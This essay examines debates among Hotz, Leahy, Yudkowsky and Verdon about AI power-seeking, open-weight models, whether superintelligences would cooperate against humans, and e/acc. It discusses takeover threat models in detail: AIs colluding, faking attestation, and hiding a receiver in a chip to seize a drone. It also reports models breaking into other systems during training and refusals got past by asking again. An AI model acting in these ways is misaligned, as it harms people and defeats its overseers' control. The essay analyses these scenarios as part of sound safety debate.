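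### Seeking power and getting it

In the last 15 minutes they discussed why an AI would seek power. Hotz thought humans want power because their ancestors fought to survive for billions of years. An AI has no such history, so he expected it to seek power mainly if somebody gave it that goal.

Leahy answered with instrumental convergence, which he illustrated with chess. A program whose only goal is to win will usually trade a pawn for a queen, because a queen gives it more options, even though nobody told it to collect queens. Hotz withdrew his objection and now thought that any strong optimizer, a system that searches hard for the best way to reach its goal, would seek power. He didn't expect GPT models to do this, but he expected people to build systems that would.

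Hotz questioned whether an AI that sought power would get it. He said that he sought power too, and people kept telling him no. Leahy thought Hotz would succeed if he were a hundred times smarter. Hotz replied that this would be true only if everyone else stayed the same. He said an AI that much smarter could take over Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but not if Azure had an equally powerful AI proving mathematically that its security was sound.

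The Azure example is the best support Hotz gave for his balance-of-power argument. A correct proof rules out a whole class of attacks, however clever the attacker is. But it doesn't stop an AI from persuading an employee to let it in, and manipulation was the threat that worried Hotz most. Leahy also doubted that human society was a good model, because most people pursue a goal for a few steps and then stop. If he's right, people may keep each other in check partly because few of them try very hard.

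Leahy then asked why Hotz's own AI wouldn't manipulate him. Hotz admitted he couldn't stop it. He said he would treat it as a friend, set it free and lobby for its rights, and he thought the people in danger were those who tried to confine an AI. Leahy said that keeping Hotz alive would still require food and space from the AI. Hotz said he could fend for himself and was ready to die on the day he couldn't.

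Leahy respected Hotz's consistency but expected an AI not to care how nicely anyone treated it. If Hotz could show him how to make one that cared, he would consider the problem solved and be happy to discuss accelerating. Hotz doubted that anyone could. About forty minutes earlier, he had said that owning the computer would make the AI his ally. In its notes for the episode, Machine Learning Street Talk wrote that he believed truly aligned AI is impossible. If it is, he would have to hope that his AI bodyguard is kind, just as he would with any other AI.

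### What a balance of power would need

Wide access could protect people if no owner suddenly leapt ahead, so that the defending AIs were nearly as capable as the attacking ones, and if defence were possible at equal strength. Suppose each owner of a powerful AI has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to launch an attack that nobody can stop. The chance of an attack that year is about 0.01 percent with 100 owners and above 99.99 percent with ten million. But if defenders can stop nearly every attack, more owners may make everyone safer, and Hotz is right to worry more about the few who could dominate the rest.

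The defenders' AIs would also have to be loyal, and Leahy had the stronger argument on this point. People don't gain power from being given AIs that nobody can control. But solving alignment would not address Hotz's concern, because he fears an AI that perfectly obeys one government.

### Open weights in 2025 and 2026

The dispute over open source has since shifted mainly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (weights) so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) dates speculation that Beijing would force its companies to close their models to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with an open-weight reasoning model. Chinese companies kept releasing open models, and in July 2026 one of these, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models.

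Kimi K3 prompted an industry campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The campaign's open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes Hotz's argument in corporate language. It warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure and argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. It also admits that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. Google and OpenAI soon signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

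Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never sought a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. In biology, he argued, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. This is a more realistic version of Leahy's kitchen device. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

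*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. That protection depends on unequal access to AI, which Hotz opposed.

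The gap mattered again with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued against reliance on Chinese models in a joint report. It wrote that an American developer had found GLM-5.3 about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete software exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee added that anyone could strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. It also cited public reports that an attacker who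 breached several large South Korean banks had used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Closed laboratories have had their own failures. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. The programmer antirez argues from the OpenAI case that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, and that open weights are the mildest of the risks. The break-ins support Hotz's refusal to trust the laboratories, but they also support Leahy, because the models did things their owners didn't want even though the companies owned the computers and ran the software.

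Others have had the same disagreement as Hotz and Leahy about what safety means. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. Platformer criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for a manifesto that treats AI safety as a matter of distributing power rather than controlling the systems.

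So far, American policy has left open models largely alone. In August 2026 the White House drew up a plan for voluntary government tests of models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would not cover open models. Xinhua's sources said officials might review those models later if their abilities jumped. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models either, though it was restricting their use in government procurement.

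## Would superintelligent machines unite against humans? George Hotz against Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hotz told Leahy that rival AIs would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky expects rival superintelligences to make a deal that leaves humans out. Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about this in a Dwarkesh Podcast livestream on Twitter and YouTube on 15 August 2023. Hotz chose most of the topics and raised objections, and Yudkowsky defended his position. Hotz had come to argue about speed, and they reached what he called the crux only in the last ten minutes.

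### Does it matter how fast AI improves?

Hotz opened by calling foom an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence that an AI on a server farm could leap ahead and kill everyone with diamond nanobots (microscopic machines made of carbon). Yudkowsky didn't offer any, because his argument depends only on a large enough gap between AI and people. He asked Hotz how big a gap would worry him.

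Hotz wanted to discuss when AI would become dangerous. He argued that a date would tell people when to shut it down, and that a slow rise would give them time to solve alignment. He also expected politicians to ask whether the danger was one, ten or a thousand years away, and thought they should. Yudkowsky replied that nobody will know exactly when dangerous AI is about to arrive. He laughed at the idea that there would be time to solve alignment, because he had seen the people working on it and didn't expect them to succeed.

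Hotz also pointed out that the economy keeps doubling and that this has mostly been good, and asked how fast would be too fast. Yudkowsky asked what was growing. He wanted to restrict weapons, viruses and AI chips, and was happy for almost everything else to grow. He confirmed that he would put the chips under international control, and both men agreed that this sounded terrifying.

Each man had some reason to think the other had conceded. Yudkowsky accepted that progress wouldn't strictly follow a hyperbolic curve, which shoots up to infinity by a fixed date, though he thought it might come close. He also said he no longer talked about AIs rewriting their own code, because people found the idea hard to believe and his argument didn't need it. Hotz took this to mean that Yudkowsky had given up on foom, and kept saying that they agreed. Yudkowsky kept replying that they still disagreed about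 foom, but that it wasn't a crux. Hotz, for his part, had said that AIs might surpass people at every task, including designing AI and manipulating humans, in ten years or perhaps fifty. Yudkowsky thought this was most of the gap between AI and human abilities that his argument needed. Hotz thought he had conceded very little, because people would have powerful AIs of their own by then.

Yudkowsky is right that a slow rise could leave humans as badly outmatched as foom would, but it could still change the odds by giving researchers more attempts at alignment and governments more warnings. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Miessler (2023) found Yudkowsky's case frightening and mostly sound, but he hoped for loud early failures. He imagined someone telling an AI agent to kill a political activist. The agent rents a swarm of drones on the dark web for $38,000, copycats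 attack dozens of other people within two days, and lawmakers pass new laws by Monday. Foom would leave no time for such a response. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written by a viewer, says that the two men passed over foom too quickly and that Hotz treated uncertainty about its date as a reason to think it was decades away.

The day after the debate, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), estimated in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that all the world's machines could do 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10²¹ calculations a second, and all human brains 160,000 zettaflops. The machines' computing power would have to double about 16 times to catch up. At his estimate of four years per doubling, this slow rise would take about 64 years.

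That sum compares the machines with all of humanity. On the same figures, one brain does about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so the machines of 2023 already had the computing power of 100,000 people. Hotz assumed that people and machines work together about equally well. When he had raised the comparison on air, Yudkowsky agreed that humans had more total computing power but called this misleading, because people are so bad at combining their brainpower. The sum also leaves out better algorithms, which let the same chips do more.

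Hotz told Yudkowsky that nobody would build a superintelligence within ten years. He admitted that prediction is hard, but pointed to his 2015 forecast that self-driving cars were more than ten years away. This was a poor example, since companies were already running driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco. He had once been gloomier. USENIX's *George Hotz*, an old speaker biography, records that he thought people had about 19 years left on this planet.

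His ten-year forecast runs until August 2033. It still holds in December 2026, because no AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. But AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress is hard to reconcile with the slow, predictable rise he described in his post, and it makes his forecast look much less likely to hold until 2033 than it did in 2023.

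### How close is the brain to the physical limit?

Hotz also doubted foom because he thought evolution had made the brain about as energy-efficient as physics allows, so a machine could not be vastly more efficient. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. When Hotz asked how far the brain was from this limit, Yudkowsky estimated a factor of a million. Hotz thought the brain might be at the limit, and wrote the next day that it seemed "pretty close".

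Anyone can check this with a short calculation. Landauer's limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature:

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit

The brain runs on about 20 watts. In the debate, Hotz put its computing power at 10¹⁶ operations a second, which gives:

20 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation

If each operation erases one bit, the brain uses about 670,000 times the minimum energy. That is nearly six orders of magnitude above the minimum, close to Yudkowsky's answer. A useful operation probably erases more than one bit, but even at 100 bits, the brain uses about 6,700 times the minimum. Each operation would have to erase about 67,000 bits to bring the brain within a factor of ten of the minimum. So Hotz's own figure for the brain's speed counts against his claim about its efficiency.

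Physicists had also expected a large gap before the debate. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, because nerves carrying a simple signal, such as an order to kick a leg, burn far more energy than the limit requires. David Wolpert gives a similar reason in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), saying that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals.

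The best case for Hotz's side came from Jacob Cannell, whose essay *Brain Efficiency* appeared on LessWrong. Cannell thought Yudkowsky didn't know the subject well enough. He argued that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch, and that moving signals around uses most of the energy anyway. A physics-based reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed his analysis. In the comments on that reply, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", because a reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle do better. Nobody knows whether such computers will ever be practical.

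So Cannell and Yudkowsky were partly measuring different things. A brain could be hard to beat with the kinds of parts engineers know how to build and still be very far from Landauer's limit. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may be about as small as physics allows, but this limit on size is only weak evidence about energy use.

Cannell argued that brain efficiency bears on foom because, if the brain is near the practical limits, an AI that matches it will already have used up most of the available improvements, and progress should slow down. A reader replied that better algorithms might matter more than better hardware. A data centre also doesn't have to run on 20 watts or fit through a birth canal, as the brain does. If Hotz is right that the brain is at the limit, and today's chips are between 10 and 10,000 times less efficient, a data centre that draws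 100 megawatts could still do the work of between 500 and 500,000 brains. Efficiency affects the electricity bill and the pace of growth, but it doesn't cap intelligence at the human level.

Hotz's argument was stronger when he said that some problems are hard for anyone. He compared designing a nanobot on the first attempt to cracking AES, a standard encryption method, which he didn't expect even a superintelligence to do. Yudkowsky asked him several times why nanobots were such a hard search problem. Hotz answered that Yudkowsky couldn't design one, which is weak evidence about what something smarter could do.

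The comparison with AES is also weak, because cryptographers designed AES so that a nearly correct key gives no hint of the right one, and nobody designed chemistry that way. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned enough from past experiments to predict new protein shapes. Hotz stressed that it needed those data and Yudkowsky stressed that it needed no new experiments, and both were right. It is still unknown whether the existing data are enough to design a working nanobot, but Yudkowsky said that his argument did not depend on nanobots.

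### Why Hotz called cooperation the crux

In the first half hour, Yudkowsky compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and the most powerful AIs to suns, and said the suns would work together against people. Hotz asked why they would, since past wars have been between humans and he saw no reason for the next one to be between humans and machines.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why superintelligent machines would unite against humans. He thought a superintelligence would want to disarm humans early, because people who can build one superintelligence can build another, which might be a serious rival. He also thought that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid fighting each other unless one could wipe the other out, because fighting is wasteful. Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same 100 units of energy, and a war over it would destroy 20. Each can expect an average of 40 units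 from fighting, but would get 50 from an even split.

Both would prefer the split, but each has to trust the other to honour it. Hotz said they couldn't, and with a few minutes left he called this the crux of the whole debate. He thought that AIs would be stuck in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs that Critch (2016) uses in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*:

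| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2 each | 0 for player 1, 3 for player 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 3 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 1 each |

A player gains one unit by defecting, whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. For two AIs, cooperating could mean keeping to an agreed border, and defecting could mean attacking across it.

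Yudkowsky said that superintelligences would have a strong motive to find a way to cooperate and would be clever enough to find one. Hotz wrote the next day that he was 99 percent sure this was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time. He also argued on air that AIs able to trust each other must have solved alignment. Yudkowsky replied that of course a superintelligence could solve alignment. Hotz's inference is doubtful, though, because an AI only has to predict whether its partner will keep one agreement, even if the partner wants something completely different.

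### How programs can cooperate by proof

Yudkowsky had co-written a paper on this problem, though he didn't explain it when Hotz raised the dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers two programs that can read each other's source code before playing the game once. Researchers call the study of such games open-source game theory.

The easiest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. Nobody can exploit it, but it is fragile. If a programmer adds a single comment to one copy, the two no longer match and both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict what it will do. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever finishes.

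FairBot avoids both problems. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the rules of proof are sound, nobody can exploit FairBot either, because it can't find a proof that a defector will cooperate.

It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. The two programs cooperate. The proof has four steps, where P stands for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

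1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will. So if P is provable, P is true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from FairBot's code, so it has a proof of its own. The system of arithmetic that FairBot uses can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P.
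4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs aren't identical, or are written in different languages. Let A be "bot 1 cooperates with bot 2" and B be "bot 2 cooperates with bot 1". The bots' code guarantees that if A is provable then B is true, and that if B is provable then A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that both are provable, so the bots cooperate.

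Neither player gains by switching to another program. If one player replaces FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the switcher's payoff falls from 2 to 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues preferred a tougher program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. This is discouraging for humans who, like Hotz, plan to survive by being nice to AIs.

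The 2014 proofs assume no limit on how long a program can search. Critch removed that assumption by limiting FairBot to proofs under a set number of characters. If the limit is very low, two FairBots defect, because neither can complete a proof. If it is high enough, they cooperate, and so do other programs that follow the same principle of fairness. Hotz was therefore wrong if he meant that limited time always rules out cooperation. But the limit needed could still be impractically high, and the theorem covers only programs that act on proofs about each other.

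In his geohot post, Hotz accepted that the result holds for the simple logical agents in the paper, but he couldn't see how practical AIs would prove anything like it about each other. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside a neural network, more or less forever. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that superintelligences need not look like that, because a capable enough language model could rewrite itself in another form.

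Hotz also doubted that AIs would write much in Coq or Lean, languages that let a computer check proofs. He thought programs in those languages were harder to search for, and that anyone who writes no bugs is working too slowly to compete. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction to Leahy the same month that an AI would defend Microsoft's cloud by proving it was secure. If AIs can prove that about a cloud service, they can presumably write small, provable programs to negotiate for them.

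One commenter on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that each AI submit a simple negotiator. The negotiators would read each other's code, and the AIs would learn only the result. Hotz had said that revealing his own code was the last thing he'd do in a negotiation, and under this scheme nobody would have to. Humans could take part too.

Language models can already do some of this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would always cooperate with a partner who always did. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds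 of revision. Some players, told to deceive their opponents, wrote feints into their code but didn't do much better than the programs they faced.

These tests show that a neural network can write and read the kind of program that open-source game theory requires. But the networks predicted each other's code without proving anything about it, and a 12 percent error rate is high when survival is at stake. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also warn against simple forecasts. They found that some programs unexpectedly cooperate and others unexpectedly defect, and concluded that researchers still understand even single games poorly.

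### How does an AI know what the other is running?

Every result so far assumes that the code an AI shows is the code it will run. An AI planning a betrayal could show its partner a harmless program and run another. It could also send an honest negotiator and ignore the deal afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who sided with Hotz imagined one AI testing another's claim to be the same model by asking for one of its internal settings. The second AI could answer correctly from a stolen copy of the model. The defender of negotiators admitted he was assuming that both sides would respect the verdict.

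Engineers have a partial answer, called remote attestation. A sealed part of a chip measures the software it loads and signs a report that a distant machine can check. An ordinary digital identity provides less, because an AI agent can hold valid credentials while it runs a compromised model, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents check each other's attested software before admitting each other to a shared task.

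Attestation also eases Hotz's worry about secrecy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a language model inside the sealed part of the chip can inspect private code and report how trustworthy it looks, without the code leaving the chip's sealed part. The report includes a fingerprint of the code, so a partner can later check that the same code is running. However, the model's assessment doesn't prove that the code is trustworthy. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that attestation can confirm which code an agent runs, but not that its intentions are legitimate.

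Attestation also requires both sides to trust the chip's maker, which is a problem for AIs conspiring against humans because humans currently make the chips. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed a test that doesn't require this trust. One AI writes a program that takes exactly 10 seconds on a known type of chip and sends it to the other. If a reply with the right secret comes back after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest possible simulation would take 20, the program probably ran on the real chip. The commenter admitted that an AI with specially built chips could still cheat.

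Copies of one model can cooperate more easily. They don't need proofs about each other's weights, because a matching fingerprint is enough for CliqueBot's strategy, and companies already run thousands of copies of a single model. The copies may have different instructions and owners, so identical weights don't guarantee a common purpose. But anyone who relies on AIs to check each other should still prefer AIs from several developers.

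Hotz has the stronger argument about proof. Nobody has shown how two large neural networks could prove to each other that they will keep a bargain. Even knowing the other side's exact weights would not be enough without a way to predict how that network will behave. But he set a very high standard. Human allies can't read each other's minds either, and they manage with reputation, hostages and the prospect of future deals, all of which the one-shot prisoner's dilemma leaves out. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's write-up, says that AIs could negotiate better than people even if they never found an unbreakable pact.

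AIs may not need to be very clever to cooperate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents built on language models tended to cooperate with each other in two competitive games when they had the opportunity. One was a Cournot game, in which rival producers decide how much to sell. Producers who cooperate in such a market sell less, and customers pay more. Humans would be in the customers' position if superintelligences made a deal with each other.

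### If the machines fight each other, why would humans survive?

Hotz said that he would fight back with his own AI and other humans, so a superintelligence looking for matter would go for easier sources first, such as Jupiter. He said it might come back for people after it had taken the other planets and built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. Patel stepped in twice to ask what this argument would achieve if it were right. He asked why the superintelligence wouldn't kill Hotz when it came back. Hotz replied that reaching that point would take a long time and would be a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that.

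According to the LessWrong discussion, Hotz expected to have about 1,000 years, and the discussion's figures can be used to check this. People now use about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of material. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids weigh about 1.44 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is 1.3 billion times as much, so use would have to double roughly 30 times to reach that amount. The summary assumes one doubling every five years and arrives at 649 years, but 30 doublings at that rate take only about 150. In his post, Hotz looked forward to an economy that doubles every two years, and at that rate the material would last about 60 years.

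A commenter noted that waste heat would slow the work, so these figures are too short if anything. But humans might die out before the AIs finished elsewhere. The same commenter suggested that AIs might put a sunshade in front of the Earth early on to cool it for later mining, killing everyone as a side effect. A finished Dyson sphere would also block the sunlight that people need to grow food.

Near the end, Patel asked why endless fighting between AIs would save humans. Hotz answered in part that nature still exists although humans dominate the planet, and that AIs might like having people around. Patel had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in April, using spruce trees as an example, and had given it up. Hotz said he looked forward to a future in which AIs fight AIs and humans fight humans. Earlier he had said his real fear was that AIs would give people everything they wanted. On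 the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had said the most obvious end for humanity was to amuse itself to death in front of an "infinite TikTok".

Hotz's belief that AIs can't trust each other does not make humans safer, because an alliance against humans would have to last only until it won. Hotz himself had described AIs with different goals forming factions, beating a rival and dividing its resources. A commenter explaining his view imagined ten AIs that agree to defeat the humans and share the proceeds. Nine of them then turn on the tenth, and the betrayals continue. Each alliance breaks down, as Hotz predicts, but by then the humans have already been defeated.

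In his closing statement, Yudkowsky compared the hope that humans could play the AIs off against each other to a perpetual-motion machine. Inventors add gears until they can no longer see the flaw in their design, but no arrangement of gears creates energy. Likewise, he said, no arrangement of superintelligences will produce a good future for people if "none of them want the good stuff". The comparison depends on that condition. Conservation of energy applies to every gear, but no law of physics prevents a developer from building one powerful AI that cares about people, and Yudkowsky himself thinks alignment is possible in principle.

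Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted to fight rogue AIs with AIs that never learn enough to join them. A system could design a computer chip from a specification without remembering earlier jobs or knowing that the chip would guide a drone hunting a copy of itself. Asking the same system to run the chip company would be far more dangerous, because it would need to know what is going on in the world. Someone replied that a superintelligence could hide a radio receiver in the chip and take over the drone. To do that, the system would need to guess from the specification and its training data where the chip was going, and have a reason to care.

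## What did accelerationists defend when questioned at length?

Hotz treated the arrival of powerful AI as something to survive, whereas effective accelerationists want it to happen sooner. Guillaume Verdon announced their movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and several users responded by asking what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Connor Leahy spent three hours on MLST in February 2024 asking the same question.

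### What the founders wrote

The founders of e/acc became friends in live audio rooms on Twitter, where they talked about the meaning of life and mocked AI safety and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They also made fun of what Verdon called the "hallmonitor complex", meaning people who want to control everyone else's lives. Verdon gave this account in March 2023, according to the diyhpl.us transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The name e/acc is a reply to EA. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale sympathetically presents the movement as a counterforce to people who spread distrust of technology.

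Jezos and bayeslord (2022) also gave accelerationism a theory based on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In their account, physics favours matter that captures and uses up free energy (the part of a system's energy that can do work), which is why life appeared and why it evolves. Intelligence helps living things find more energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of these organisms. The founders conclude that people should speed this process up and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

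The founders distrust central control. They argue that a planner has incomplete information and a crude model of a system too chaotic to steer, and that if someone corrupts the top of a hierarchy, everything below it goes wrong. They prefer markets in which many people try different things. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They have no particular loyalty to biology, and Verdon expects intelligence to need other kinds of bodies to reach the stars.

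Verdon still held most of these views in 2026, when he spoke to Hsu, a sympathetic physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold. He said he measured progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, the score is:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

Here P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and scores about 0.73, while a civilisation that captured all of the sun's output would score about 2.1. The score depends only on the amount of power used, so a planet of contented people and a planet of paperclip factories would score the same if they used equal amounts.

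### Would Verdon ban anything?

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon eventually agreed that some might have to be, in a discussion that took about a quarter of an hour, going by MLST's chapter list. They then discussed leaded petrol, which governments banned because it damages children's brains, and people kept driving after the ban.

Leahy explained on Twitter afterwards that he asks questions like this before arguing about whether AI is dangerous, to find out whether a yes would change the other person's mind about anything. Some of his opponents had said they would publish an AI even if it were dangerous, so there was no point in trying to convince them that it was. Verdon's answer was therefore a concession, because it left him and Leahy to argue about which technologies to restrict and when. It is also hard to reconcile with the founders' advice to let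 the free market find uses for each new technology.

Leahy then raised an extreme case. Physicists have considered whether empty space is a "false vacuum", meaning it is not in its lowest energy state. If so, a collapse to a lower state would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Leahy asked what people should do if someone discovered how to trigger such a collapse. About an hour later, when Verdon said that e/acc was about free energy, Leahy asked whether its supporters should therefore want the collapse.

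This is a fair question to ask anyone who takes a goal straight from physics, because an equation contains no exception for disasters, though one viewer called it bad faith. Verdon could give a good answer, since the founders want energy to go into maintaining and enlarging civilisation, which a collapse would end. But that answer makes civilisation the thing that matters, and energy use only a rough guide to how it is doing.

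Verdon offered his own extreme case, in which a civilisation that had stopped growing might be unable to defend itself against dangerous aliens. He made the same argument to Hsu with an asteroid that only an advanced society could deflect. These are good reasons to want growth, and they assume only that people want to survive, without relying on thermodynamics.

### Does a tendency towards growth give anyone a reason to favour it?

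Nearly an hour into the debate, Leahy said that he valued happiness, friendship and puppies. Verdon asked him why he liked friendship, then explained that evolution had built this liking into humans. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The distinction goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who observed that people can't work out what they should do from facts alone.

The founders' argument has a problem before it reaches that gap. They rely on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in simplified form is:

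P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the entropy, roughly the disorder, that a process produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely to happen as its exact reverse, which explains why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. The formula compares a process with its own reverse, but the founders use it to compare different futures, which also depend on how fast each process runs. The founders also build on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who has proposed that energy flowing through matter can push it towards lifelike arrangements, but this is a hypothesis about how life began, not a law about economies. Thermodynamics also provides little information about speed. For example, it favours diamonds turning into graphite at room temperature, but the change is too slow to notice.

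Even if the physics were right, that would not make it a good guide to what people should want. A commenter on the founders' text imagined a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines, saying the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but the patient still has good reason to want treatment.

Verdon's best reply is that people have no real choice. He told Hsu that people must "accelerate or die", because everything has to compete to keep existing, and societies that slow down will lose to those that don't. This is a better argument because it appeals to something people already want. Anyone who wants their children, culture or ideas to last needs energy and has to adapt. But this is a reason to grow only as far as growth helps those things last. If the fastest growth comes from machines that replace them, the same wish is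 a reason to slow down.

He also told Hsu that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, so people should aim for survival directly. Humans may feel pain because it helped them survive, but it doesn't follow that survival is the only thing worth caring about. Parental love exists because it helped spread genes, yet few parents would swap their child for two strangers with more of their DNA.

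Verdon also does not consistently value survival above everything else. When Hsu asked him to describe a future in which AI's opponents had won, he imagined a world government using a single AI to manipulate everyone, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He argued that such a society would be fragile, but he also called it "no way to live", a judgement about people's lives that can't be derived from measurements of free energy.

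### Fighter jets and dice

Leahy next asked whether the blueprints of the F-16, an American fighter jet, should be open source, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. The jet is a poor test, because anyone who downloads the blueprints still needs factories, engines and pilots, while someone who downloads an AI model has the working product. The questions led to eight minutes of debate on whether technology helps attackers more than defenders, which Leahy had already argued about with Hotz.

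Leahy said that AI was only the most urgent example of what worried him, and that he would have worried about nuclear weapons if he had been born fifty years earlier. He thought that if a civilisation kept developing more powerful technologies without trying to control them, one would eventually destroy it, just as someone who keeps rolling dice will eventually roll the fatal number.

Humanity's chance of long-term survival depends on whether the annual risk of extinction falls over time. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 5 percent chance of lasting three. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98 percent. Leahy wanted policy and better institutions to bring the risk down. Verdon did not object in principle but said it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right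 time would be, and Verdon would say only that it wasn't now, so Leahy shouted that Verdon didn't have a plan.

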